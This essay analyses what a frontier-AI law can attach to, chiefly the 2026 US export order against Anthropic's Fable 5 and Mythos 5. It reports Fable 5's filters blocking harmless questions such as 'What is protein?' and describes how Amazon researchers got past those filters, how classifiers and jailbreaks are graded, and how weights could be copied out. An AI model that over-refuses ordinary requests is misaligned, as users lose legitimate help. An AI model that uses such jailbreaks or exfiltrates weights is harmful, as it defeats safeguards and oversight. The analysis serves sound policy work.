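# What to regulate in a frontier AI model: the model, its capability, its weights, its prompts or the cybersecurity work it does

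## What a rule about a frontier model can be attached to

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Those behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude write text, answer questions and examine computer code. Their skill with code worries governments, because a model that finds a flaw in a program can help the program's owner fix it or an intruder break in. Any law meant to limit such dangers needs a regulatory target, the thing that makes the law apply. In June 2026 the US government targeted two models by name, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, while laws in the EU, California and New York target models by the amount of computation used to train them. A law could also target a file, a test score, a kind of request, a kind of work or a company.

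A rule's target determines when the rule applies, but not what it requires. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, distinguish a rule's trigger, the fact that makes it apply, from its substance, the duty it imposes. The two can concern different things. For example, a statute could apply to every developer that has trained at least one model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and require each one to watch for saboteurs among its own staff.

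A rule that imposes a heavier duty needs a more precise trigger, because a mistaken ban deprives every user of the model, while a mistaken notification only creates some paperwork. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, accept the amount of training computation as a first filter for deciding which developers must notify the government and test their models, but they consider it too crude to determine which safety measures a model needs.

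### What a model consists of

A model is a very large set of numbers, together with the software that arranges them and calculates with them. In training, the developer runs data through the model and a computer adjusts the numbers step by step. The resulting numbers are the weights. They fit in files, and anyone with the files, the software and enough hardware can run the model. Heim and Koessler call the weights and source code the model, and they call everything around them the system, including the interface through which other programs send requests. They also note that regulators have no shared boundary between the two, so a law that uses either word has to define it.

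Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). It measures an amount of work, not a speed. Third Way, a US think tank, likens it to the number of times the beads move on an abacus. By Heim and Koessler's figures, one Nvidia A100, a data-centre chip, performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations in a week at full speed. About 53,000 of these chips would therefore need a week to perform 10²⁵ operations, the threshold at which EU law presumes that a model poses a systemic risk.

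A capability test measures what a model can do after training rather than what went into training it. The tester gives the model tasks, such as finding flaws that the tester knows are in a program, and counts the successes. A capability threshold is the level of measured ability at which a duty or restriction begins. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) acknowledges that capability is an imperfect proxy for risk, but capability is easier to evaluate.

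The score also depends on elicitation, the effort the tester makes to bring out what the model can do. Ball and Ramakrishnan point to OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, which does better on many tasks when it has more computing time. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) adds that tools and memory built around a model of modest ability can turn it into a powerful agent, a program that carries out a series of actions by itself. A test result therefore describes a model with a certain amount of computing time and certain tools, and a law that relies on the result has to specify both.

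### One request through a hosted model

A law could attach to a class of users or to a prompt pattern, which is a recognisable form of request. Suppose a hospital programmer pastes code from the patient-records software into a hosted model, which runs on its provider's servers, and asks it to find and fix the flaws. She writes the prompt, and the provider decides who can have an account. Ansari found that all four large providers in the study (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon's cloud business) can identify accounts and trace requests to them, though not with the full identity checks that financial regulators demand of banks. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* points out that nationality and location are harder to establish, because users can misstate both.

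The prompt then goes to a classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers and blocks those that look dangerous. The provider builds it and decides how strict to make it. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a system that notifies the user when the classifier blocks a request and sends the request to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8. A law could require such a classifier, or list the requests that it must block. The production system in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) uses two classifiers in sequence, adds only 3.5 per cent to the computing load and refuses only 0.05 per cent of ordinary traffic. Those figures predate Fable 5, whose classifiers Anthropic deliberately set to block many more harmless requests.

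Some users will try a jailbreak, a way of prompting that gets past the safeguards. Anthropic grades jailbreaks by what they unlock. A minor one yields answers that the classifier blocked out of caution but that were very probably harmless. A narrow harmful one unlocks a specific dangerous behaviour, and a universal one unlocks a whole class of them. Anthropic wrote in its statement on the June order that it suspects no provider can currently make a model perfectly resistant. The company has an interest in that view, but the second update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, supports it. The update reports that skilled attackers given ten attempts got past safeguards about half the time. A law requiring models to resist every jailbreak, however minor, would probably forbid every hosted model.

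Once the prompt is through, the provider's servers run the weights on it. At this stage a law can attach to the model's name, to the weights as a file that the provider must guard or may not send abroad, to the compute used to train them, or to a test score. The provider controls the weights, though sometimes they sit on a cloud company's machines. One set of weights can be released under more than one name. Anthropic released the same underlying model generally as Fable 5, with strong safeguards, and to a few trusted partners as Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards. A rule that named only Fable 5 would therefore miss Mythos 5, which a rule about the weights would cover.

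A rule can also be attached to a model's output. Just Security's article argues that US export law already covers output, because the law defines controlled technical data by its content, regardless of who or what produced it. The Law Reform Institute asked models from four leading US developers plain questions, without jailbreaks. Each model gave information that would probably count as controlled military data in at least one category. Nobody built anything from the answers to check whether they were right, so the test shows that models produce such material but not how good it is.

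The programmer can repair the flaw herself or pass it to a colleague who runs a penetration test, an authorised attack on the hospital's systems to find weaknesses. A penetration test is a workflow, a sequence of steps with a purpose, and a law can apply to it whichever tool is used. A criminal's steps look much the same. According to a later Anthropic post on its safeguards, the difference is the context, meaning who is doing the work and under what authorisation. The hospital knows this context, but the model's provider sees only the code and the question.

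### The same request without a provider

With an open-weight model, whose developer publishes the weights for anyone to download, most of this path disappears. The programmer can run the model on the hospital's own computer without an account, a provider's classifier or a log kept outside the building, and anyone else can do the same on theirs. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) credits open models with wider access and new research, but notes that a developer cannot recall them and that users can bypass the built-in safeguards through fine-tuning, a short course of further training. The *International AI Safety Report* put their lag behind the leading models at less than a year in November 2025.

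A law can still apply to the publication of a model's weights, when there is a developer to regulate. After that, as *Who Can Say No?* (2026) puts it, "there is no company for a supervisor to sit inside". The law can then reach only the people who use the model and the businesses that host copies. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that closing access to open models, without other measures, moves demand to less visible suppliers. It cites some signs of this shift, such as the spread of compressed copies, but presents them as suggestive.

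### Five questions about a target

How well any of these targets works depends on whether the law can define it clearly enough for people to know in advance if the rule covers them, and whether anyone can observe it. It also depends on whom the state can hold to the rule, what remedy follows a breach, and what the rule wrongly covers or misses.

*Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, explains that definition matters because a developer that cannot tell whether a rule applies will either comply needlessly or break it by accident. Training compute works well by this standard because a developer can estimate it before training begins, whereas capability works badly because developers generally cannot measure it until training is over. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) favours a definition based on dangerous capability but acknowledges that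 someone must then assess a model before knowing whether the rule covers it.

But compute is only a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk, and such proxies become outdated. LawAI gives the example of US export controls in the 1990s, which defined a supercomputer by its theoretical operations per second. Ordinary commercial machines soon exceeded the threshold, and the Clinton administration had to revise it repeatedly. Eventually the measure became obsolete, and for several years the controls did little or nothing.

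Even "model" is hard to define. Developers fine-tune existing models, combine them and connect them to new software, and Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt that legislators can write a general rule for when the result is a new model. They would rather attach the rule to companies, such as those that spend more than $1 billion a year on research and development of advanced general-purpose AI. This avoids having to define a new model, and spending changes more slowly than technology and is easier for legislators to follow.

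What a regulator can observe depends on who has the evidence and whether they want to share it. Ansari rates twenty ways to monitor, verify or restrict a model in use, and judges that fifteen rely on technology that large providers already run. The ratings are one author's, though a second rater checked seven of them. They assume a cooperative provider and a user with low or moderate skill. None of the twenty is adequate against a state that runs the model itself, and the ratings do not apply to downloaded copies. Ball and Ramakrishnan stress a further problem with rules based on capability, which is that developers have a reason not to look for dangerous abilities if finding one brings them under the law.

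Ansari distinguishes four parties who could be held responsible: the developer who trains a model, the deployer who serves it, the user, and the person who fine-tunes it or builds tools around it. One company may fill several of these roles, or each role may belong to a different party in a different country. Export law requires an "exporter". When a user abroad extracts controlled information from an American hosted model, the most defensible candidate, according to Just Security's article, is the company that deployed the model. Civil liability for export violations is strict, so a jailbreak would not automatically excuse the company.

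The possible remedies depend on what the regulated party still controls. A provider can close an account, tighten a classifier or withdraw a hosted model, as Anthropic did for all users when the June order took effect. A court can fine a company that published weights unlawfully, but the fine doesn't remove the copies others have downloaded.

The last question concerns two kinds of error. A rule is over-inclusive if it covers harmless cases that its purpose does not require it to cover, and under-inclusive if it fails to reach harmful cases that its purpose requires it to reach. Suppose a law forbids anyone to search software for flaws with AI and obliges providers to refuse such requests. The law is over-inclusive because it deprives the hospital programmer of a tool for protecting patient records. It is also under-inclusive, because a criminal who has downloaded an open-weight model can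 still search the same software. The law forbids this, but no provider is there to refuse his requests. An exception for people who have the owner's permission would help the hospital, if someone can check the permission, but would not stop the criminal.

Filters make the same kind of mistake on a small scale. The day after Fable 5's launch, the question "What is protein?" triggered a switch to a weaker model, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. With a numerical threshold, lawmakers can reduce one error by accepting more of the other. Heim and Koessler observe that a low compute threshold may cover too much and a high one too little. The ban on flaw-searching has no number to adjust, and it covers both too much and too little.

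What counts as an error also depends on the standard a government uses. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) contrasts controls based on uplift, meaning what a model adds to what people can already do with other tools, with controls based on the mere presence of a sensitive ability. Restricting a model that finds only flaws rival models also find is over-inclusive under the uplift standard but correct under the presence standard. The uplift standard restricts less harmless work, but a regulator has to know what every competing model can do. The presence standard is far easier to administer, but it would cover nearly every frontier model. The best argument for it is that nobody can take back an ability once it has spread, so a government that waits for proof of uplift may act too late.

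## A named model: the US order against Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The simplest way to regulate a model is to name it. Officials don't have to define a capability or count operations, and the company that receives the order knows which product it covers. On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the US Commerce Department issued an order naming both models. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, describes this as the first known use of US export controls against a particular frontier model. Anthropic switched both models off for all users worldwide. Commerce withdrew the order after 18 days, before any court ruled on its legality.

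### What Amazon's researchers asked the model to do

Anthropic had itself warned about models of this class. In April 2026, it shared its first Mythos model with only a limited group of companies and institutions because it thought the model's skill at finding software flaws made wider distribution too risky (Fortune, 2026). Fable 5, the public version released on 9 June, had filters meant to restrict that skill. According to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a reprinted Reuters report, a person close to the company said that Anthropic had tested Fable 5 with the government beforehand and received its approval for the release.

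Researchers at Amazon then found a way past the filters. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) reports that officials learned of the finding through Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy.

On the evening of the order, Anthropic described the method in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. The method was essentially to ask the model to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws in it, which is what the hospital programmer asked for in the earlier example. Anthropic mentioned only a few minor flaws, all already known. In its 30 June post, it added that in one case the model had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw.

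Officials described the result more gravely. David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI, said that the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon", according to Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026). *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, summarises press reports that the method gave access to the model's unrestricted abilities, such as finding previously unknown flaws and writing working exploit code. A short program that triggers a flaw could fit both Anthropic's description and Sacks's. But the accounts conflict on whether the flaws were already known and what else the method would have given access to.

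The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank that opposed the order, quotes a security researcher who reviewed the findings and said the Amazon team was "asking questions normal defenders would ask AI". Her assessment supports Anthropic's description of the request, but not its claim that the flaws were trivial.

The two sides also disagree about what happened before the order. Sacks says the administration asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and turned to export controls only when the company refused. Reuters reported that officials contacted the company on Friday 12 June, the day of the order. If both accounts are right, Anthropic had hours to respond. The company wrote that evening that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak and thought the order was a misunderstanding.

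### The letter and the shutdown

The letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time. It was an "is-informed" letter, which Commerce uses to tell one company that it now needs a licence for a specified export. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprinted Bloomberg report, quotes the sentence that imposed the requirement. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required a licence for any export, re-export or transfer within a country of "the Mythos or Fable models" to any destination or any foreign person, anywhere in the world. He threatened criminal and civil penalties and cited a risk that military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia would obtain the models, but gave no technical details.

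Under US export law, a foreign person is roughly anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a permanent resident, or any company incorporated outside the US. The order therefore covered a Canadian programmer in Toronto, a French student in Boston and many of Anthropic's own engineers. It did not cover American users, but Anthropic cut off everyone because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. The law firm Spencer Fane says in *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) that Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply. Spencer Fane represented a customer that sued over the order, so it isn't a neutral observer.

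On Sunday 14 June, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including some from Nvidia and Adobe, asked the government to lift the restrictions. Anthropic's technical staff met officials at the Commerce Department the next day.

In a second letter, on 26 June, Lutnick wrote that Commerce had evaluated the "diversion risks", the risks that the model would end up with the wrong users, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He exempted a list of trusted organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Commerce was now regulating by user as well as by model. Anthropic described the organisations as American ones that operate and defend critical infrastructure. The letter did not exempt Fable 5, so for four days selected organisations could use Mythos 5,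 the version with fewer safeguards, while the public could not use Fable 5.

Lutnick lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after Anthropic had trained a new classifier to block the reported technique, and Fable 5 returned the next day. According to Spencer Fane, his letter recorded three commitments by Anthropic: to detect and address security risks, to work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and to report malicious activity. The order had covered only two models, but the commitment on standards also covers models Anthropic had not yet built. Lutnick reserved the right to restore the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. He set no criteria for doing so and promised no notice, hearing or appeal.

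### The authority for the letter

Lutnick relied on two provisions. Section 4817(b)(1) of title 50 of the US Code, part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows Commerce to place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The second provision is in the Export Administration Regulations, which Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers under that act. Section 744.22(b) of those regulations allows BIS to tell a company that it needs a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach a military-intelligence user in certain countries, including China and Russia.

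The letter's form is its least doubtful part, because BIS had already used is-informed letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China. These letters take effect immediately, without the public notice and comment that a new regulation normally requires.

Section 4817 is harder to rely on. An export-control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used the power before. On 18 June, four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, wrote to Lutnick about a neighbouring paragraph of the statute (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They read it as requiring consultation between agencies and public notice before Commerce identifies an emerging technology. They asked whether Commerce had done this and, if not, on what basis it had skipped the process. The order came three days after release, too soon for public notice about these two models. The word "interim" helps the government,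 since it suggests that some controls may come before the full procedure.

Section 744.22(b) fits the order's stated concern but does not support its breadth. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported offensive abilities give the fear of foreign military intelligence some factual basis. But it calls it unprecedented to require a licence on that basis for every foreign person, whatever their country or purpose. Commerce could answer that the provider of a hosted model cannot tell a Russian intelligence officer from a Canadian programmer, so every foreign account carries some risk of diversion. That reasoning would also apply to American accounts, which the order did not restrict, because an intelligence officer can pose as an American.

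Both provisions also require something for Commerce to control. The regulations cover goods, software and "technology", which roughly means information needed to develop, produce or use another item. Earlier policy controlled model weights, but the Trump administration rescinded that control. According to Mayer Brown, treating a whole model as the controlled item would be new. Lutnick did not say which other items Fable 5 was needed to develop, produce or use. The regulatory definition of technology includes the word "models", but it has done so since at least 1996, long before the word could have meant a language model.

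The regulations also exclude published software, a category that covers widely disseminated software. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers this exception a plausible defense for Anthropic. The exception suits open-weight models better, because Fable 5's users could query the model but could not obtain a copy. Anthropic would therefore struggle to argue both that its users never receive the software and that it has already released the software to the public.

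### Whether using a hosted model is an export

Under the regulations, a company exports an item when it sends or takes it out of the United States. It also makes a deemed export when it releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States. The regulations treat that release as an export to the person's country of citizenship or permanent residence.

The definition plainly covers a foreign Anthropic engineer who works with the weights. Rozenshtein considers weights the clearest case because they are the technology itself. He adds that a control limited to weights would not affect ordinary users but would bar foreign staff, including some of the researchers needed to repair the safeguards.

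It fits a customer much less well, because she never sees the model's weights, source code or architecture. Harvard Law Review cites a 2016 BIS rule under which a release has to reveal the technology. Under that rule, a brief look at an item or a theoretical chance to access the technology is not necessarily a release. If a prompt and its answer reveal nothing about the model's technology, there is no deemed export when a French student in Boston uses Fable 5.

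The main obstacle to applying the order to users abroad is the government's own past advice. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS said that remote use of cloud software is not an export if the provider transfers no technology or source code, because a provider of computing services ships nothing to the customer. The opinions were still on the bureau's website when Mayer Brown wrote at the end of June 2026. According to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026), cloud companies had organised their compliance around this view for nearly twenty years. An agency can change its position, but in Mayer Brown's reading, Lutnick appears simply to have assumed in his letter that BIS already had the power to restrict such use.

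It is also unclear whether the letter restricted remote access to the models. The sentence that Bloomberg quoted covers exports and transfers but does not mention remote access. Alasdair Phillips-Robins, a former senior policy adviser at Commerce, called the letter "so badly drafted it might not restrict API/chatbot access at all", in a post quoted by Gizmodo. (An API is the interface through which other programs use the model.) On that reading, Anthropic could have left its public service running and kept only its foreign staff away from the weights. Commerce probably did mean to restrict remote access, since the June 26 exemption for outside organisations would have achieved little if such access had needed no licence. Anthropic also had good reason to take the broader reading because it faced criminal penalties.

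Sanctions law, which the Treasury administers, has the advantage of covering services as well as goods, and US sanctions on Russia already apply to some cloud-based services. But Harvard Law Review finds it an even weaker legal basis. The underlying statute forbids controls on "informational materials", which arguably include a model's answers, and the Treasury has no direct equivalent of the is-informed letter.

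### The case for the government

Export controls have long covered software and knowledge as well as goods, and the precautionary argument for the suspension starts there. In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, the export lawyer Dilyn Loveless argues that if officials believed a jailbreak could give foreigners dangerous hacking abilities, the cautious course was to stop access first and settle the technical dispute later. Commerce could restore the service afterwards, but could not undo an attack. The argument supports a brief suspension better than an open-ended one like this, for which Lutnick's letter set no end date or test for ending it.

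Commerce could cite distillation to show that access is itself a transfer of technology. Distillation means sending a model a great many questions and using the answers to train another model, which picks up some of the original's abilities. Anthropic itself has complained that DeepSeek and other foreign laboratories have done this to its models. If enough answers can reproduce part of a model, the line between using it and obtaining it is less clear than the advisory opinions assume.

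Harvard Law Review compares distillation to reverse-engineering software. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and convert it into object code, which computers run. A skilled engineer can work back from object code to source code with a great deal of labour, yet the regulations expressly exclude object code from deemed exports. If the possibility of recovering source code doesn't make a copy of a program a release, it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make a conversation one. The analogy isn't perfect, because distillation can be automated, while object code has to be unpicked program by program. But distillation takes a huge volume of questions, which a provider can look for, so the risk would justify limits on bulk use much more readily than a ban that stops someone in Toronto from asking a single question.

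Rozenshtein sets out a theory that avoids the problem of release. Under this theory, an answer is itself controlled technology if it contains information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, such as software for cyberattacks, and the provider clearly releases that technology by sending the answer to the user. Just Security's article on model outputs, discussed above, made a similar argument about military data.

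This is probably the government's best legal theory, but it supports a narrower order than the one Lutnick issued. He named two models and identified no category of answer. Most answers from Fable 5 have nothing to do with hacking. To ban them all, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters were too weak to separate the dangerous answers from the rest, which is what the two sides disputed. The ban would also cover answers the model had not yet given, and BIS has said that potential access is not a release.

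A later rule suggests that the government now takes a broader view of its powers. In November 2026 BIS issued an interim rule against renting advanced chips in third countries to Chinese companies. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* explains that the bureau now considers such rentals to have been illegal since 2023, which surprised many in the business. The rule concerns hardware exported for a Chinese customer's benefit. A hosted model whose weights never leave the United States is a different case, but the bureau's old position that computing services fall outside export law no longer looks secure.

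### Weaker models and the same flaws

Anthropic's main factual objection was that the Amazon report showed nothing special about Fable 5. It gave the same material to other models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, were among those that found the same flaws. For the one flaw that Fable 5 had shown how to exploit, all eight comparison models that Anthropic lists produced the same demonstration:

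- Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8
- OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5
- Kimi K2.7

Haiku 4.5 matters most in this list because it is one of Anthropic's small, cheap models, and if even it could write the demonstration, the task was easy.

Anthropic designed and ran this comparison while its newest product was off the market and it was preparing to sell shares to the public, so it had strong reasons to want this result. It did name the models, so anyone with the Amazon report could repeat the test. By Anthropic's account, researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation also tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

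Even if the comparison is accurate, it shows only that the answers in the report gave an attacker no uplift, not what else the same technique might have unlocked. The government had a reason to treat Fable 5 differently from Haiku 4.5, because Fable 5 shares its underlying model with Mythos 5. Anthropic itself describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. A hole in Fable 5's filters could in principle give an attacker that ability, which Haiku 4.5 does not have.

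The dispute therefore depends on how broad the jailbreak was. Anthropic maintains that it was minor and exposed no ability unique to Mythos. Neither Sacks's phrase about a cyber weapon nor Lutnick's letter provides evidence of more than that. To show a wider danger, the government would have had to try the same technique on harder targets.

### What the order caught and missed

The order covered far more than the reported problem. Amazon's researchers had obtained answers about flaws in code, but the licence requirement applied to foreign users for any task, from writing exploits to translation. Anthropic could not separate users by nationality, so the shutdown also affected Americans, whom the order did not cover. Anthropic said the model was deployed to hundreds of millions of people. Commerce could have restricted only a specific function, such as finding flaws in code, and left the rest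 of the model available.

Companies had also built the models into their own products. Greenberg Traurig warned clients that an internal tool or automated agent might send requests to Fable 5 without anyone choosing it, especially if the software switches to the newest model automatically. Even though the order named the models, a firm with foreign staff had to search its systems for such connections, including ones hidden behind aliases or fallback settings.

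The order also took a tool away from defenders. It covered Mythos 5, although the reported jailbreak concerned Fable 5 and Mythos 5 was already restricted to trusted partners who used it to protect systems. According to Axios, the shutdown weakened allies' cyber defences. Lutnick's exemption of 26 June partly addressed this by restoring the model to selected American organisations, but foreign partners still had to wait.

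The order also did not cover any other model that could do what the Amazon report described. According to Anthropic's results, a foreign intelligence service could have got the same findings from GPT-5.5 or from Kimi K2.7, whose developer Commerce has little power over. Rozenshtein wrote that the government reportedly had no plans to impose similar controls on comparably capable models. The House members asked Commerce whether other models had the same capability, whether it had judged them all by the same standard, and whether it intended to send similar letters to other developers.

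An order against a named company also invites the suspicion that the company is the real target. In March the Defense Department had declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a dispute over military use of its models. When Commerce issued its order, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated it as proof that the Pentagon had been right to break with the company. Amazon's warning gives an independent reason for the order, and these events don't show that it was a punishment. But Commerce had published no standard that anyone could use to check. Two weeks later the government treated OpenAI more gently. It asked the company to release GPT-5.6 first to a small group of approved customers, and OpenAI did so without a licence order.

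Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could instead use existing export law by identifying the technical characteristics that make a model worrying and publishing them under 0Y521, a temporary category for items not yet on the control list. Every developer would then know the standard, which would also cover rival models with the same characteristics. Commerce would need a measurement it could defend in public, and the question of remote access would remain.

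### The lawsuit and Congress

Legion LegalTech, a US company with employees in Canada, had built its legal software on Fable 5. On 23 June it sued in the federal court in Washington to have the order annulled. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026), Legion claimed a contractual right to use the model and argued that Commerce had exceeded its powers under the Export Control Reform Act. Legion also argued that the model's answers were informational materials.

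Legion dropped the case after access returned, as its lawyers at Spencer Fane confirmed in *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). Commerce's reading of "export" therefore remains untested. The next company to receive such a letter will face the same choice between complying immediately and risking penalties.

The House members had asked Commerce twelve questions, including which criteria would lead it to withdraw the licence requirement, and wanted answers by 26 June. No published reply from Commerce has been found. The letter of 30 June listed Anthropic's commitments, but another company could not tell from that list what it would have to do.

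A bill already before Congress would fill the gap in the law. The House passed the *Remote Access Security Act* by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, five months before the order. Its sponsors were thinking mainly of Chinese companies that rent American chips in foreign data centres, but the text is broader. It would let Commerce regulate a foreign person's access to a controlled item over a network from another location, if the Commerce Secretary finds that the use could seriously endanger national security or foreign policy. That wording would cover a French student in Boston who connects to a server in Virginia.

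The bill would remove the strongest objection to the June order, because Commerce would no longer need to call a conversation an export. It would not settle whether a model is an item that Commerce may control, and it would not require the department to treat equally capable models alike. Commerce would have to keep two congressional committees informed of planned regulations but would not need their approval.

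The bill's existence also counts against the order, because Congress would hardly need to grant Commerce power over remote access if Commerce already had it. BIS itself had supported the bill, as WilmerHale notes in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), apparently because it thought the statute had to change. That support is evidence of how the agency understood its powers, but it doesn't prove what the 2018 act means, since legislators sometimes spell out an existing power to end an argument about it.

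After the House vote the bill went to the Senate Banking Committee, and in November WilmerHale still described it as a proposal. It lapses if it is not enacted before that Congress ends in January 2027. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that in early December congressional leaders agreed to attach three other export-control bills to the annual defence bill. One would restrict remote use of advanced chips by Chinese AI companies. As Eastland describes them, all three deal with chips and the machines that make them, and none deals with the use of a hosted model.

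## Model weights: the US export control that was never enforced

Commerce wrote a general rule on model weights seventeen months before it named two Anthropic models in a letter. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), which lawyers call the AI Diffusion Rule, on 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office. Most of the rule concerned advanced chips, but it also required an export licence for the weights of the most powerful models, which it listed under ECCN 4E091. (An ECCN, or Export Control Classification Number, is the code exporters use to look up the restrictions on an item.) BIS never enforced the entry, and deleted it in November 2026 in a rule that restricted renting chips instead.

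### Which weights the rule covered

BIS feared that advanced models would help people without expert training make weapons of mass destruction, and would support cyberattacks and mass surveillance. It based the control on training compute rather than on tests for these abilities. According to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, BIS considered compute a reasonable proxy for a model's performance and set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's. A company would have needed a licence to send the closed weights of a model above that threshold to any other country.

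The rule's conditions depended on which of three tiers the destination country was in. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* explains that nobody could export the weights to Tier 3, which included China and Russia. Elsewhere outside the United States, only companies with headquarters in Tier 1, a group of close allies, could store the weights, and only in data centres that met strict standards for cybersecurity, physical security, staff and supply chains. Much of the rule on weights therefore concerned the data centres that stored them.

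BIS did not control published weights, or the weights of closed models less powerful than the best open-weight model. The threshold would therefore have risen as open models improved. If BIS had compared models by compute, as it did for the basic threshold, and a developer had published a model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations, a closed model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ would no longer have been controlled.

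This was a crude version of the uplift standard. A government gains little by restricting a model's weights when anyone can download a better model. But a foreign laboratory could have loosened the American control by publishing a large model. Compute would also have been a poor measure of how capable the best open model was. A laboratory that matched a leading American model with a fraction of the compute would have made the control pointless without moving the threshold. A large, mediocre model from a wasteful laboratory could have raised it.

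*The Open-Weight Paradox* objects that the exclusions confined the control to a narrow class of models and left most open development outside it. Oddly, the exclusions also meant that a developer would have needed a licence to send a powerful new model's weights to one laboratory in India, but not to post them on the internet for anyone to download.

The rule was less strict on foreign staff than the June 2026 letter. Chris McGuire, who worked on AI and chips at the State Department and the White House, recalled in ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod* that the Biden administration generally exempted its controls on emerging technology from the deemed-export rules because it worried about the effect on business inside the United States.

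### A file with a holder

Weights are easier to define than most regulatory targets because they exist as a file. Before publication, the developer or a cloud company working for it holds that file. A regulator can identify that company, inspect its security and fine it if the file is exported without a licence.

The file is also easy to move. Suppose a model's weights consist of 2 trillion numbers, called parameters, each stored in one byte. The file is then 2 trillion bytes, or 2 terabytes, which fits on one hard drive. A line rated at 10 gigabits per second carries 1.25 billion bytes per second, because a byte has eight bits, so it can send the file in 1,600 seconds, or about 27 minutes.

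A law can require the developer to slow this down by limiting outgoing traffic from the servers that store the weights. At 10 megabits per second, the same transfer takes 18 and a half days, which gives the security staff time to notice. The limit would hardly affect customers, since the answers they receive are text and contain very little data. An employee could still carry the weights out on a drive, so the developer also has to control who can enter the building and what they can plug in.

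Running the model is harder than copying it, because the weights have to fit in the chips' memory. An Nvidia H100 commonly has 80 gigabytes, so 2 terabytes of weights fill at least 25 of them. A home computer can't hold that much, but a company or a well-funded criminal group can rent 25 chips.

The definition is harder to apply once someone alters the file. A regulator can identify an exact copy by its digital fingerprint, a short code computed from the file's contents, but changing one number changes the fingerprint. In a 2024 report on open models, NTIA, the US agency that advises the president on telecommunications, described several ways to customise weights with far less computing power than training takes. Quantization stores each number less precisely, pruning removes some of the numbers, and merging combines several models. A workable control therefore has to cover derived versions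 too. Defining controlled weights by their training compute helps, because a compressed copy has the same training history as the original, but an inspector who finds an unknown file on a server cannot determine that history from the numbers.

### From weights to rented chips

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the Diffusion Rule. On 13 May, BIS, now under the Trump administration, announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it. Industry had protested, as had allied governments that disliked their place in the tiers. The text stayed in the regulations for another eighteen months, and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes continuing uncertainty about which parts were still valid.

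When Lutnick wrote to Anthropic in June 2026, the regulations still contained an entry for model weights, ECCN 4E091, that his department was not enforcing. The entry would have been an awkward basis for his letter anyway, because it controlled the transfer of weight files and Anthropic's foreign customers never received any.

The replacement took effect on 19 November 2026. It removed 4E091 and most of the Diffusion Rule, which BIS noted "has never been enforced", according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Its new control concerns chips. US law already stopped Chinese companies from buying the most advanced chips, but they could rent time on them in Malaysia or Singapore. BIS (2026) presented the rule as a way to stop them from using data centres in third countries to get around the restrictions. BIS also said that the Treasury and the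 National Security Council had directed and written the rule, an unusual remark that WilmerHale reads as a sign of disagreement inside the government.

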